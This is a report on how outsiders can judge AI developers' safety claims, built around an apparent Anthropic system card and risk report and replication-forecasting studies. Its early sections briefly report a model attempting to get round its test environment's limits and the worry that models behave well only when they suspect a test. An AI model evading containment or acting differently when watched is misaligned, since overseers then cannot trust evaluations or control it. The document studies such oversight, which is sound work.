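# Independent assessment of AI developers' safety claims: who can judge them and how well

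## What developers claim and how a judge's accuracy is measured

Independent assessment of AI safety claims means checking, from outside a company, what the company says about the safety of its AI. A safety claim is a developer's statement about what its system can do, how well its safeguards work, how the system tends to behave, how large a risk is, or whether the company followed its own policy. The highest-stakes claims come from frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train systems at or near the highest level of capability.

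Developers hold most of the evidence for these claims. They run most of the tests, sometimes on versions of a model that nobody else can use, and decide how much to publish. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that the public has learned about the technology and its risks mainly from the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of these companies, argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains. A third-party assessor is a person or organization outside the developer that tries to supply such scrutiny by testing a system or reviewing the developer's evidence. How far anyone should trust an assessor's verdict depends on how well people judge technical claims in general and how much of the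 evidence the assessor can see.

### One system card

On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released a large language model, Claude Opus 5.5, with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model and its conclusions about the model's safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 is a useful example because its executive summary mixes statements that need different kinds of evidence.

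Some of these claims are counts that Anthropic published from its own tests. In one evaluation, Opus 5.5 tried to get round the limits of its assigned environment about 85% less often than two earlier Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic also ran an automated behavioural audit, in which software looks for bad conduct in simulated situations. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the audit covered roughly 2,000 scenarios and that the model did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure. However, when Anthropic tested the model as an agent carrying out tasks on a computer, without the extra safeguards that apply to customers' use, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate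 of the models compared.

A measurement of this sort is fairly plainly true or false, because anyone with the same model, scenarios and harness (the tools, instructions and software around a model during a test) could rerun the test and see whether they get a similar number.

Anthropic's overall assessment in the card is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, is low. This rating is an inference rather than a test result, and Anthropic refers to its August *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasoning. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that a given risk from its systems is at a stated level. This one makes eight claims. Four of them are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, that severe misalignment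 pervading a model without anyone's knowledge is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low. Two more concern the chance that the company's defences would stop a catastrophe if one of these judgements were wrong. The remaining two are that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low and that the company's "threat modeling is sufficient".

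Several of these steps are themselves estimates in words, such as "somewhat unlikely". The claim about threat modelling is essentially that Anthropic has thought of the dangers that matter, and it is hard to imagine a measurement that could establish this. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than the company believes. If so, the favourable counts from the behavioural audit are weaker evidence too, since a model might behave well only when it suspects a test.

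Recent history shows how much the rating depends on judgement. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, Anthropic said it had moved the rating from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had left it more uncertain. Another reader of the same incidents could have moved the rating further or left it unchanged.

In a third kind of statement, the developer places its model above or below a capability threshold. Anthropic names such thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published policy on severe risks. In the card, the company treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel ones. On AI research and development, it writes that its internal measures show no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the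 pace of its work.

A threshold claim depends on a measurement, an inference and a definition, and the company wrote the definition and can change it. The August risk report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Much depends on how the wording is interpreted, such as how many months make an acceleration "sustained" and how much of a speed-up is attributable to AI rather than to more staff or computing power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, gives the card's estimate of the speed-up as at least 1.5 times. If that is right, the estimate is a lower bound and does not rule out a speed-up of 2 times.

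A reviewer can therefore accept a developer's risk rating but doubt its threshold claim. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the non-profit AI evaluator METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What a reader can check from the text alone

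A careful reader who has only the published documents can learn the most by comparing them. In the card, Anthropic supports its conclusion on AI research by saying that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR (2026), one of the outside testers, published a summary of its work on the model, which included capability tests on five tasks with access over 10 business days. METR states there that it did not mean to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not try to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's sentence may well be accurate, but "consistent with" is a weak relation. In METR's case, it means that an outside group looked at a related question and did not report a contradiction.

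Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), begins with performance and price and turns in its second paragraph to the behavioural audit, on which the model did better than any other the company has tested. The model's poor rate of refusing malicious requests appears in the card's executive summary. The two results come from different tests and do not conflict, but someone who read only the announcement's opening paragraphs would get a rosier picture than someone who read the card. Publishing the poor result counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, but it does not show that the company published every poor result.

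Without a laboratory, a reader can also accept all the figures and check whether the conclusion follows. For example, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 capabilities because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in that earlier model. This reasoning is sensible, but any mistake in the verdict on Mythos 5.1 would carry over to the verdict on Opus 5.5, and the newer model may have improved on the other weaknesses.

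Readers cannot check the figures themselves. A fall of 85% could be from 20 attempts in a thousand runs to 3, or from 20 in a hundred to 3, and those would be very different models. Even if the company published the underlying counts, readers would have to take them on trust. Brundage and colleagues name three things that outsiders can rarely establish from public information: the precise conditions of a test, whether its result holds beyond those conditions, and whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. The last is the hardest to check, because readers cannot find a test that the company left out of its report. Anthropic acknowledges that current evaluations cannot identify every potential failure before release, according to Help Net Security.

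### Borrowing from the study of scientific claims

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires a collection of claims whose truth somebody later established. AI safety has few such collections, but the social and behavioural sciences have several, because researchers there have spent more than a decade repeating one another's studies. Usually, organisers select published findings and judges state how likely each one is to hold up. Other teams then repeat the studies, and the organisers compare the forecasts with the results.

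The US defence research agency DARPA funded SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields from criminology to sociology. In *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the Center for Open Science, which coordinated the replications, distinguishes three terms that people treat as the same in ordinary speech and in much scientific writing.

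Reproducibility means that the same analysis of the same data gives the same result. SCORE's teams examined 600 papers, but only 24% had data available. Of the 143 papers they could test, they reproduced the published results at least approximately for 74% and precisely for 54%.

Robustness means that other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar result. For each of 100 papers, at least five analysts studied the original question using methods they chose themselves. Only 34% of their reanalyses gave an effect within a narrow range around the published one, though 74% led to the same conclusion as the original paper.

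A finding is replicable if testing the same question on new data gives a similar result. Of 164 papers, 49% met the usual criterion, which requires a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. Effects in the new data were on average less than half the original size.

The three properties are only modestly correlated, according to the Center for Open Science, so someone who is good at predicting one may not be good at predicting the others. This matters because most studies of judges test replicability, including many described as being about "reproducible" research. SCORE's human forecasters were also predicting what would happen with new data.

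The same distinctions apply to a system card. If an assessor receives Anthropic's logs from the containment test, recounting the attempts checks reproducibility, and applying a different but defensible rule for what counts as an attempt checks robustness. Writing new scenarios and running the model through them checks replicability. The recount could confirm the 85% figure, yet the figure could be much lower on new scenarios. A prospective user of the model should care most about the result on new scenarios.

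The comparison may not hold well. Someone judging a psychology paper can read the whole paper, and a rule fixed in advance determines whether the replication succeeded, whereas someone judging a safety claim often has less to read and no such rule. Safety claims are probably harder to judge. If so, scores from the scientific studies would overstate how accurately people judge AI developers' claims, but this is a guess until someone scores the same people on both.

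### How to score a judge

Suppose a judge gives each of n claims a probability p that it will hold up. The outcome o is 1 if the claim held up and 0 if it did not. Σ means "add up over all the claims".

Classification accuracy is the share of claims that the judge puts on the correct side of 50%:

classification accuracy = (claims with p above 50% that held up + claims with p below 50% that failed) / n

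It is the figure that most summaries quote. It means little without the base rate, the share of claims in the set that hold up:

base rate = (1/n) Σ o

A judge who answers yes to every claim has a classification accuracy equal to the base rate, which is the share of claims that hold up. If that share is below half, a judge who always answers no scores higher, at 1 minus the base rate.

The AUC (short for "area under the curve", after the graph from which statisticians first computed it) asks only whether the judge ranks claims in the right order. It is the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half:

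AUC = (true–false pairs with the true claim rated higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (number of true claims × number of false claims)

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The size of the probabilities makes no difference to the AUC.

Calibration concerns exactly that size. Among all the claims to which a calibrated judge gives 80%, about 80% hold up, and likewise at every other level x:

(claims rated x that held up) / (all claims rated x) = x

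The last two measures compare each probability directly with what happened. Absolute-error accuracy subtracts the average distance between them from 1, so that higher is better:

absolute-error accuracy = 1 − (1/n) Σ |p − o|

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts, squares the distance before averaging, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − o)²

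A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0. Someone who answers 50% to everything has 0.25.

A made-up example with ten claims, seven of them true, shows how much the measures can differ. Judge A gives every claim a 100% chance of being true. Judge B cannot tell true claims from false ones but knows that about seven in ten hold up, and so gives each claim 70%. Judge C can partly tell them apart, and gives 90% to six claims, all of them true, and 60% to the other four, one of which is true.

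| Judge | Classification accuracy | AUC | Absolute-error accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100% to every claim | 70% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| B: 70% to every claim | 70% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| C: 90% to six, 60% to four | 70% | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.13 |

All three have a classification accuracy of 70%, which is the base rate. The headline "judges were right 70% of the time" would apply equally to a person who says yes without reading, a person who knows one background statistic, and a person with real insight into the individual claims. C's insight shows up in the AUC. Of the 21 pairs of a true and a false claim, C ranks 18 correctly and ties on 3. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 19.5/21, or about 0.93.

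C's weakness is calibration. Only one of the four claims that C rated at 60% held up. If C had answered 100% instead of 90% and 25% instead of 60%, classification accuracy would have risen to 90% and the Brier score would have improved to 0.075. The AUC would have stayed at 0.93 because the order of the claims would not have changed. B is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify which claims are false.

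Neither A nor B can tell one claim from another, and B at least is honest about it. Yet A has the better absolute-error accuracy, 0.70 against 0.58. B makes seven errors of 0.3 and three of 0.7, which average 0.42, whereas A makes three errors of 1 and no others, which average 0.30. The Brier score ranks B above A.

This is no accident of the numbers. Suppose a judge privately believes that a claim has probability q of being true, and reports p. The expected absolute error is

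q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q)

which is a straight line in p. Whenever q is above one half the line slopes downwards, so the judge does best to report 100%, whether q is 0.95 or 0.55. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The judge cannot control the second term on the right. The first is smallest when p equals q, so the judge does best by reporting honestly. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Absolute error is not proper, so in a study that ranks participants by it, a bold participant can beat a careful one with the same knowledge, and a method that pushes answers towards the extremes can appear to add insight.

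### Claims without an outcome

Every formula above except the one for the expected score contains the outcome o or a count that depends on it, but for a safety claim there is often no value of o to enter. Reported measurements are the easiest case because someone with enough access can repeat the test. A threshold claim can have an outcome if the parties agree beforehand on what would count as crossing the threshold. It is much harder to assign an outcome to a rating such as "low".

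Suppose one judge puts the chance of a catastrophe from a given model at 1% and another puts it at 10%. They would give a government very different advice. Yet if no catastrophe occurs, their Brier scores on that forecast are 0.0001 and 0.01, both close to the perfect score of 0. Twenty such models without a catastrophe would begin to separate the judges, because that outcome has a probability of about 82% if the first judge is right and 12% if the second is. But this calculation assumes twenty independent trials at a constant risk, and successive models from a few companies meet neither condition. As long as no catastrophe occurs, a judge who declares every model safe has a classification accuracy of 100%, and the AUC is undefined because there are no false claims to rank below the true ones.

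Warnings can also change the outcomes they predict. If an assessor reports a serious danger and the developer responds with stronger safeguards, the harm may never occur, and the assessor will appear to have been wrong.

One substitute is to score a judge against the later verdict of someone who saw more of the evidence. This measures agreement with the better-informed judge, whose own accuracy is also unmeasured. Outsiders may not be able to follow that judge's reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

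## Laypeople and specialists judging research claims on their own

The simplest way to use a replication project to test people's judgment is to have them read about each finding and predict, without conferring, whether it will replicate. Researchers have tried this with students, paid online workers, economists and cancer biologists, and some of these groups did worse than chance.

### Laypeople with a prepared description

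Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology about 27 high-profile findings. Just over half were first-year students at the University of Amsterdam. About a third worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and the rest came through social media. Other teams had repeated all 27 studies in two large projects, the Social Science Replication Project and Many Labs 2, and confirmed 14 of the findings, a base rate of 52%.

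The participants read descriptions of the studies instead of the papers. Hoogeveen and her colleagues, who work in a psychology department, rephrased the replication projects' descriptions for laypeople. Each gave the research question, the method and the key finding in a few sentences. For example, the key finding in one was that people who compared themselves with a respected and well-liked person reported lower well-being afterwards.

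That was all the information 123 of the participants had. The other 110 also saw a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if the effect is real divided by the probability of the same data if it is not. They didn't need to know statistics to use it, because the number came with a verbal label. For instance, a factor of 11.9 was labeled "strong evidence" (Singal, 2019, *Want to know whether a psychology study will replicate?*).

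Participants who had only the description were right 59% of the time, and those who also saw the strength of evidence were right 67% of the time. Always answering yes would have scored 52%, so the description added about 7 percentage points and the evidence another 8. A further analysis separated the ability to tell which findings would replicate from a general tendency to say yes, and attributed the above-chance score to ability (Association for Psychological Science, *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*). Participants did also tend to say yes, expecting about 75% of the findings to replicate (Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou, *What Does It Mean If the Public is Decent at Predicting Replication?*, Social Science Space, 2020).

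The crowd did much better than its average member. Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, a blog synopsis, ranks the findings by the average confidence of both groups combined. Participants largely agreed that ten findings would replicate, and nine did. They largely agreed that four would not, and none did. Opinion was split on the other 13, of which five replicated. Treating these three bands as three ratings gives an AUC of about 0.84. That figure is somewhat flattering, because nearly half the participants had seen the Bayes factors and because the line between agreement and a split is a matter of judgement. Still, averaging many opinions can rank claims well even when each opinion is only slightly better than chance.

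The finding that laypeople trusted least was that looking at an image of Rodin's *The Thinker* lowers people's belief in God. According to Singal, the original study reported a drop of 20 points on a 100-point scale, and its lead author later called it "outright silly". People also doubted that washing one's hands removes worries about a past decision. They believed that donors avoid a charity when they learn how much of their money will go on administration, and that finding did replicate. Of the ten findings they trusted, the only one that failed to replicate was about comparing oneself with a well-liked person, and that finding sounds reasonable. These examples suggest that people used common sense, which helped them reject far-fetched claims but not a plausible claim that was wrong. In the interview, Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou recommend treating lay disbelief as a red flag that calls for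 more evidence.

### Laypeople with the papers themselves

In *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022) had laypeople read parts of the original papers instead of a prepared description. They used 89 papers from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, an earlier effort to repeat published experiments, and recruited 405 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker earned $6 for a task that covered two papers and typically took half an hour. For each paper, the worker read the title, the abstract and the section on one experiment. Wang and colleagues left out the results because they were long and full of statistical terms.

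The workers picked out the sentence that stated the main finding, reported how many people took part in the experiment, and rated how well they understood the abstract and how surprising they found it. They also estimated the probability that repeating the experiment would produce the same finding. Each paper received about 50 sets of answers.

The workers made an effort. They gave the right number of participants in 92% of answers. On average, 26 of a paper's 50 readers chose the same sentence as its main finding, compared with about 7 if they had picked at random. In two-thirds of answers, they said they had at least a general idea of what the abstract claimed.

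Their forecasts were still nearly useless. The average forecast was above 50% for all 89 papers, so the crowd in effect answered yes every time, and its classification accuracy was the base rate of 40%. Always answering no would have scored 60%. The forecasts also failed to put the papers in the right order. Their correlation with the outcomes was −0.18, which is slightly in the wrong direction but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

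Wang and colleagues then sorted the answers by how well the worker claimed to understand the abstract:

| Worker's understanding | Average forecast | Share that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| No idea | 61% | 52% |
| Rough guess | 65% | 44% |
| General idea | 70% | 41% |
| Clear | 74% | 32% |

Workers trusted a finding more when they understood it better, but the findings they understood better replicated less often. This lower replication rate could be chance, because the relation is not statistically significant in a comparison of whole papers. But at every level of understanding, workers' forecasts had no relation to whether findings replicated, so even workers who clearly understood an abstract were no better at telling sound findings from unsound ones than workers who had no idea what it meant.

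The likely reason is that understanding a paper means knowing what the researchers did and concluded, whereas whether the result will recur depends on how strong it was compared with the random variation in the data. The workers had not seen the results, and they seem to have taken ease of reading as a sign of truth. They also gave lower forecasts to surprising findings. That cue apparently served Hoogeveen's participants well, but here surprise had no reliable relation to replication. Workers found most of the claims unsurprising, and the papers' average surprise ratings were close together, so there were few wild claims that common sense could have helped them reject.

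Wang and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to the workers' ratings. It had an AUC of about 0.60 and an accuracy of about 60%, no better than always answering "no". Since the raw forecasts tended slightly in the wrong direction, the model presumably achieved these results by reversing them.

### Researchers answering surveys

Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled surveys from four replication projects, covering 103 findings. Before the results were public, the projects had asked researchers for the probability that each finding would replicate. The researchers had links to the original papers and the replication plans, so they could see far more than the laypeople in either study. Gordon and colleagues averaged the probabilities for each finding and counted an average above 50% as a prediction that it would replicate.

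| Project | Findings | Base rate | Best score from one constant answer | Survey accuracy | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 63% (no) | 58% | 55% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% (yes) | 61% | 71% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 54% (no) | 67% | 65% |
| Social Science Replication Project | 21 | 62% | 62% (yes) | 86% | 61% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 51% (no) | 66% | 61% |

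In two of the projects, researchers did clearly better than they would have by giving the same answer every time. In economics they only matched that baseline, and on the Reproducibility Project: Psychology they fell below it. Wang and colleagues took their 89 papers from the psychology project, while Hoogeveen and colleagues took their 27 findings from the two projects on which researchers did well. Much of the gap between the two lay studies may therefore come from the choice of papers.

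These surveys used the word "expert" fairly loosely. Participants worked in the right discipline but did not need to have studied the topic of any given paper. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) describes how they were recruited. For the economics project, invitations went to a professional mailing list and to the editorial boards of leading journals, and participants needed at least a master's degree. The psychology project recruited through the mailing lists of groups interested in replication, and its participants were active researchers ranging from graduate students to professors.

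The researchers' 66% is the score of an averaged panel and the laypeople's 59% is that of a typical individual, so the 7-point gap doesn't measure the effect of training. Hoogeveen's laypeople would have scored about 72% as a panel if they had done no better than a coin toss on the 13 findings that divided them. Researchers scored 76% on the two projects from which those findings came. This comparison is rough, partly because some of the laypeople had the Bayes factors, but it suggests a smaller advantage from training.

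The researchers' doubts were more accurate than their endorsements. Of the 22 findings that the surveyed researchers collectively predicted would fail to replicate, 20 did fail, while 33 of the 81 they predicted would replicate did not. Gordon and colleagues caution that two of the projects had limited statistical power, so some of the failed replications may have been wrong, which would make the endorsements look less accurate than they were.

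Forecasts based only on the p-values in the original papers would have been about as accurate as the panel's. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Gordon and colleagues found that findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and the others only 28% of the time. Someone who predicted replication only for findings at or below that threshold would have been right 72% to 74% of the time, compared with 66% for the surveys. In a smaller test on COVID-19 preprints, forecasts based on the p-value alone were right for 76% of claims, and survey averages for 72%.

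### Two tests that specialists failed

There is no original p-value until someone has run the experiment. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research...*, asked researchers about 22 hypotheses that another team was about to test in an online game. The hypotheses came from established theories about what motivates groups to innovate, but the experimental design was new. A hypothesis counted as supported if the effect went in the predicted direction with a Bayes factor of at least 10.

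Participants had to hold a master's degree or be working on related topics. The 39 participants included 8 PhD students and 26 academics, ranging from postdoctoral researchers to full professors. The organisers offered payments based on the Brier score, so participants' best strategy was to report the probabilities they believed.

The data supported only 6 of the 22 hypotheses. The average survey forecast fell on the correct side of 50% for 11 of the 22, while a judge who always answered no would have been right about 16. The published forecasts give an AUC of about 0.59, which is better than guessing but, with so few hypotheses, could easily be luck. A prediction market among the same people did not do reliably better. Neither an academic post nor self-rated expertise on the topic was associated with smaller errors.

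Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, used a much stricter definition of an expert. They invited corresponding authors on papers that cited or resembled the first six mouse studies in a project to replicate cancer research, as well as people whose names came up three times in a search. The 138 who took part had published an average of about 90 papers each. They saw the original study, the key figure and the replication plan.

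On average, these experts gave a 75% chance that a replication would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Five of the six replications had reported results by the time of the analysis, and none had found such an effect. If each had independently had a 75% chance of finding one, all five would fail about once in a thousand times. Excluding forecasts of exactly 50%, only 20% of the experts' forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. The paper on COVID-19 preprints quotes 30% for this study, but that covers only the three experiments that a comparison group of trainees also judged. The experts' average Brier score on this question was 0.55, compared with 0.25 for someone who answers 50% to everything.

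They did better, at 64%, when judging whether the new effect would be at least as large as the original. But they had an obvious reason to doubt that it would be, because a new effect would match or exceed even an accurate original estimate only about half the time.

Knowledge of the specific topic did not help. Benjamin and colleagues found each expert through publications connected to a particular study. Only 13% of the experts' forecasts about significance were on the correct side for that study, compared with 24% for the other studies. More confident experts also did worse. Researchers with a higher h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written, did somewhat better, but every replication failed, so anyone who was consistently pessimistic would have scored well.

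The experts may also have been right about the underlying biology even though they misjudged the replications. Critics called two of the replications uninterpretable, and the original laboratories often had to reconstruct materials that were no longer available. These problems would excuse the experts' faith in the original papers, but the experts had read the replication plans and did not foresee them.

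### What the better results depended on

Strength of evidence is the best-supported explanation of good performance. Information about it raised the laypeople's score within a single experiment, and the p-value predicts replication without human judgment. However, it is not enough, since the cancer researchers had the original papers and still expected the replications to succeed. Plausibility helps only when a set contains some far-fetched claims.

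Judges may do better when the new test is close to the original one, but this is less certain. The failed forecasts for the 22 hypotheses fit this idea, because forecasters had to predict how theories would fare in an unfamiliar game. But Viganola and colleagues note that the small sample or the unusual statistical criterion might also explain the failure. They also cite an earlier project in which researchers' forecasts of effect sizes in new studies correlated at 0.71 with the results. Specialists' judgments were least accurate for the cancer replications, even though the teams followed the original experiments as closely as they could.

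The claim that laypeople can judge research rests on work that specialists did beforehand. In Hoogeveen's study, specialists picked one finding from each paper, stated it in plain words, calculated the strength of the evidence and labelled it. Wang's study, often treated as a counterexample, doesn't isolate the effect of removing this help, because its papers and participants also differed from Hoogeveen's. To isolate that effect, a study would need to give similar people the same findings with and without the descriptions.

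In Wang's study, workers who clearly understood an abstract forecast no better than the others, which casts doubt on the idea that the descriptions helped mainly by making the findings easier to understand. Perhaps a plain description helps by removing the technical wording that makes a weak claim look solid. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original text gave workers an impression of rigour that raised their forecasts.

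AI developers usually write the descriptions of their own safety claims. The executive summary of a system card is short and fairly readable, like Hoogeveen's descriptions, but the developer has a stake in whether readers believe it. Hoogeveen and her colleagues had no such stake in any of the 27 findings, and none of these experiments tested how well laypeople judge claims when the person summarising the evidence wants a particular answer. A label such as "strong evidence" helped because it came from a calculation on published results, whereas developers often call a risk "low" without any such calculation.

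## Structured review in two rounds

A person who judges a finding alone has nobody to point out a detail they missed. The repliCATS project, a team based at the University of Melbourne that supplied human forecasts to the SCORE programme, had reviewers work in small groups and give two estimates, one before and one after comparing reasons. It used the IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The protocol is a variant of the Delphi technique, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see one another's answers and then revise their own.

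### The steps and the errors they target

*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop in which each reviewer began alone. Reviewers received a summary of one claim, with the statistical test, effect size and sample size, along with the paper's abstract and a link to the full text. They then estimated the probability that the claim would replicate, before seeing anyone else's answer. This prevents anchoring, in which the first number people hear pulls their own estimates towards it, and keeps junior members from deferring to senior ones.

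Reviewers gave three numbers in a fixed order, as the repliCATS project's *Resources for repliCATS participants* explains. They first think of every reason the claim might fail and set a lower bound. They then think of every reason it might hold up and set an upper bound. Finally, they weigh the two sides and give a best estimate. This process is meant to reduce overconfidence by making people look for evidence against their first impression.

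It is unclear whether this order works. The project's guide tells participants that good evidence supports it, but *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation with the repliCATS...* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) also cites evidence against it. The bounds are also hard to interpret, because a replication either succeeds or fails, and neither outcome can show that "40% to 80%" was the right range for its probability.

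Reviewers also wrote down their reasons. The group then saw everyone's estimates and reasons under code names, so that an argument would not gain weight from its author's status. Anonymity is weaker in a workshop, where the same five people go on to discuss the claim face to face. According to Pearson, Fraser and colleagues in *Eliciting group judgements about replicability*, remote groups protect anonymity better but are less diverse, because people with similar expertise tend to choose the same claims.

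The discussion is meant to correct misunderstandings and bring out information that only one member has. A facilitator encourages people to explain unusually high or low estimates and to raise counterarguments. In the workshop, discussion most often helped by clarifying the claim. One reviewer lowered their estimate from 70% to 50% after realising that the sample size did not match the reported statistics.

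Discussion can also spread a mistake, or lead a group to answer a different question from the one it was asked. One participant noticed that the others were mostly criticizing the study's method. A replication would use the same method, so those objections gave little reason to expect a different result. Fraser and colleagues likewise point out that some badly designed studies will replicate every time because each replication repeats the flaw.

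Finally, each reviewer gave a new estimate in private, and the project combined these by formula. The group never had to agree, which removes the pressure to give in to the majority or to whoever argues longest. But a persuasive colleague who is wrong can still influence the private estimates.

### Combining five estimates

The choice of formula can matter a great deal. Suppose that five reviewers have finished their second round on one claim, with these invented results:

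| Reviewer | Lower bound | Best estimate | Upper bound | Distinct reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 90% | 2 |
| B | 45% | 65% | 85% | 1 |
| C | 40% | 60% | 80% | 2 |
| D | 15% | 55% | 95% | 1 |
| E | 5% | 10% | 25% | 4 |

Four reviewers lean towards yes without much confidence. E suspects that the researchers ran many tests and reported only the one that worked, and is fairly sure that the finding will fail.

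The mean of the best estimates is (70 + 65 + 60 + 55 + 10) / 5 = 52%. The median, the middle value when the estimates are in order, is 60%. The median would still be 60% if E had said 59% instead of 10%, so using it keeps one wild answer from distorting the group's result but also discards most of what E knows.

Another method averages the log-odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), and the calculation takes their natural logarithm, averages over the n reviewers and converts the result back:

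L = (1/n) Σ ln(p / (1 − p))

group estimate = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

The five log-odds are 0.85, 0.62, 0.41, 0.20 and −2.20. Their average is about −0.02, which converts back to 49%. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so a confident estimate such as E's affects the average more than it would in a simple mean.

A weighted average gives each reviewer a weight w:

group estimate = Σ wp / Σ w

One simple way to reward narrow intervals is to set w to 1 divided by the interval's width. The widths here are 40, 40, 40, 80 and 20 points, so the weights are in the ratio 2 : 2 : 2 : 1 : 4. This gives a group estimate of 44%. If w is instead the number of distinct reasons, the estimate is 42%.

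The same five people therefore predict success under the mean and the median, and failure under the other three methods. Anyone who chose the method after seeing the estimates could pick one that gives the verdict they want, which is a good reason to fix the method in advance. The repliCATS project preregistered several of its methods, putting them on public record beforehand.

None of the methods can show whether E is right. Weighting by interval width favors confident reviewers, whether or not their confidence is justified. Reviewers could pad their comments if they knew that reasons counted.

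*Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared 21 methods of combining forecasts on data from the repliCATS workshop, and some of them on two sets of geopolitical forecasts. On the workshop data, Brier scores ranged only from 0.11 to 0.15. The mean and median were among the weaker methods, and four of the five methods with the best Brier scores used interval width in some form. Weighting by reasons produced comparatively poor Brier scores. Hanea and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a firm ranking.

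The strongest method overall took the mean and pushed it away from 50%. With the setting used for the workshop data, a mean of 52% becomes about 56% and a mean of 70% becomes about 94%. This improves the Brier score when a panel is usually on the correct side and worsens it when the panel is usually wrong. It doesn't change the classification accuracy or the AUC. Hanea and colleagues also tuned the setting on claims whose outcomes they knew, which nobody can do with a new claim.

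Individual answers give some support for using interval width. Wintle and colleagues found that, before discussion, an interval 10 points wider was associated with a best estimate about 2.4 points further from the outcome. However, people who habitually gave narrow intervals were no more accurate than people who gave wide ones. Part of the association may also arise because an estimate near 0% or 100% leaves less room for a wide interval.

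### The test on 25 claims

The workshop took place in Rotterdam in 2019, alongside a conference on improving psychological research. The 25 participants were mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, and 18 of them had experience with replication studies. They worked in five groups of five, and every group reviewed the same 25 claims from earlier replication projects. The base rate was 52% (13 of the 25 claims).

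The average forecast of all 25 people was on the correct side of 50% for 21 of the 25 claims (84%). The average participant was correct on 75%, according to Hanea and colleagues. Fraser and colleagues report an AUC of 0.94 for the pooled forecasts, equivalent to ranking the true claim above the false one in about 147 of the 156 possible pairs.

These results come from a single experiment. Fraser and colleagues cite an earlier version of Wintle's paper as the source of their validation study, and Hanea and colleagues analysed the same 25 people and 25 claims. The three papers are therefore based on the same 21 correct answers and are not independent confirmations.

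Getting 21 of 25 claims right rules out luck as the whole explanation, because a judge with a 52% chance of being right on each claim would do at least that well less than once in a thousand attempts. But 25 claims are too few to measure accuracy precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 94%, which includes the 66% that Gordon and colleagues found for ordinary surveys of researchers. The 625 individual estimates do not remove this uncertainty, because they all concern the same 25 outcomes.

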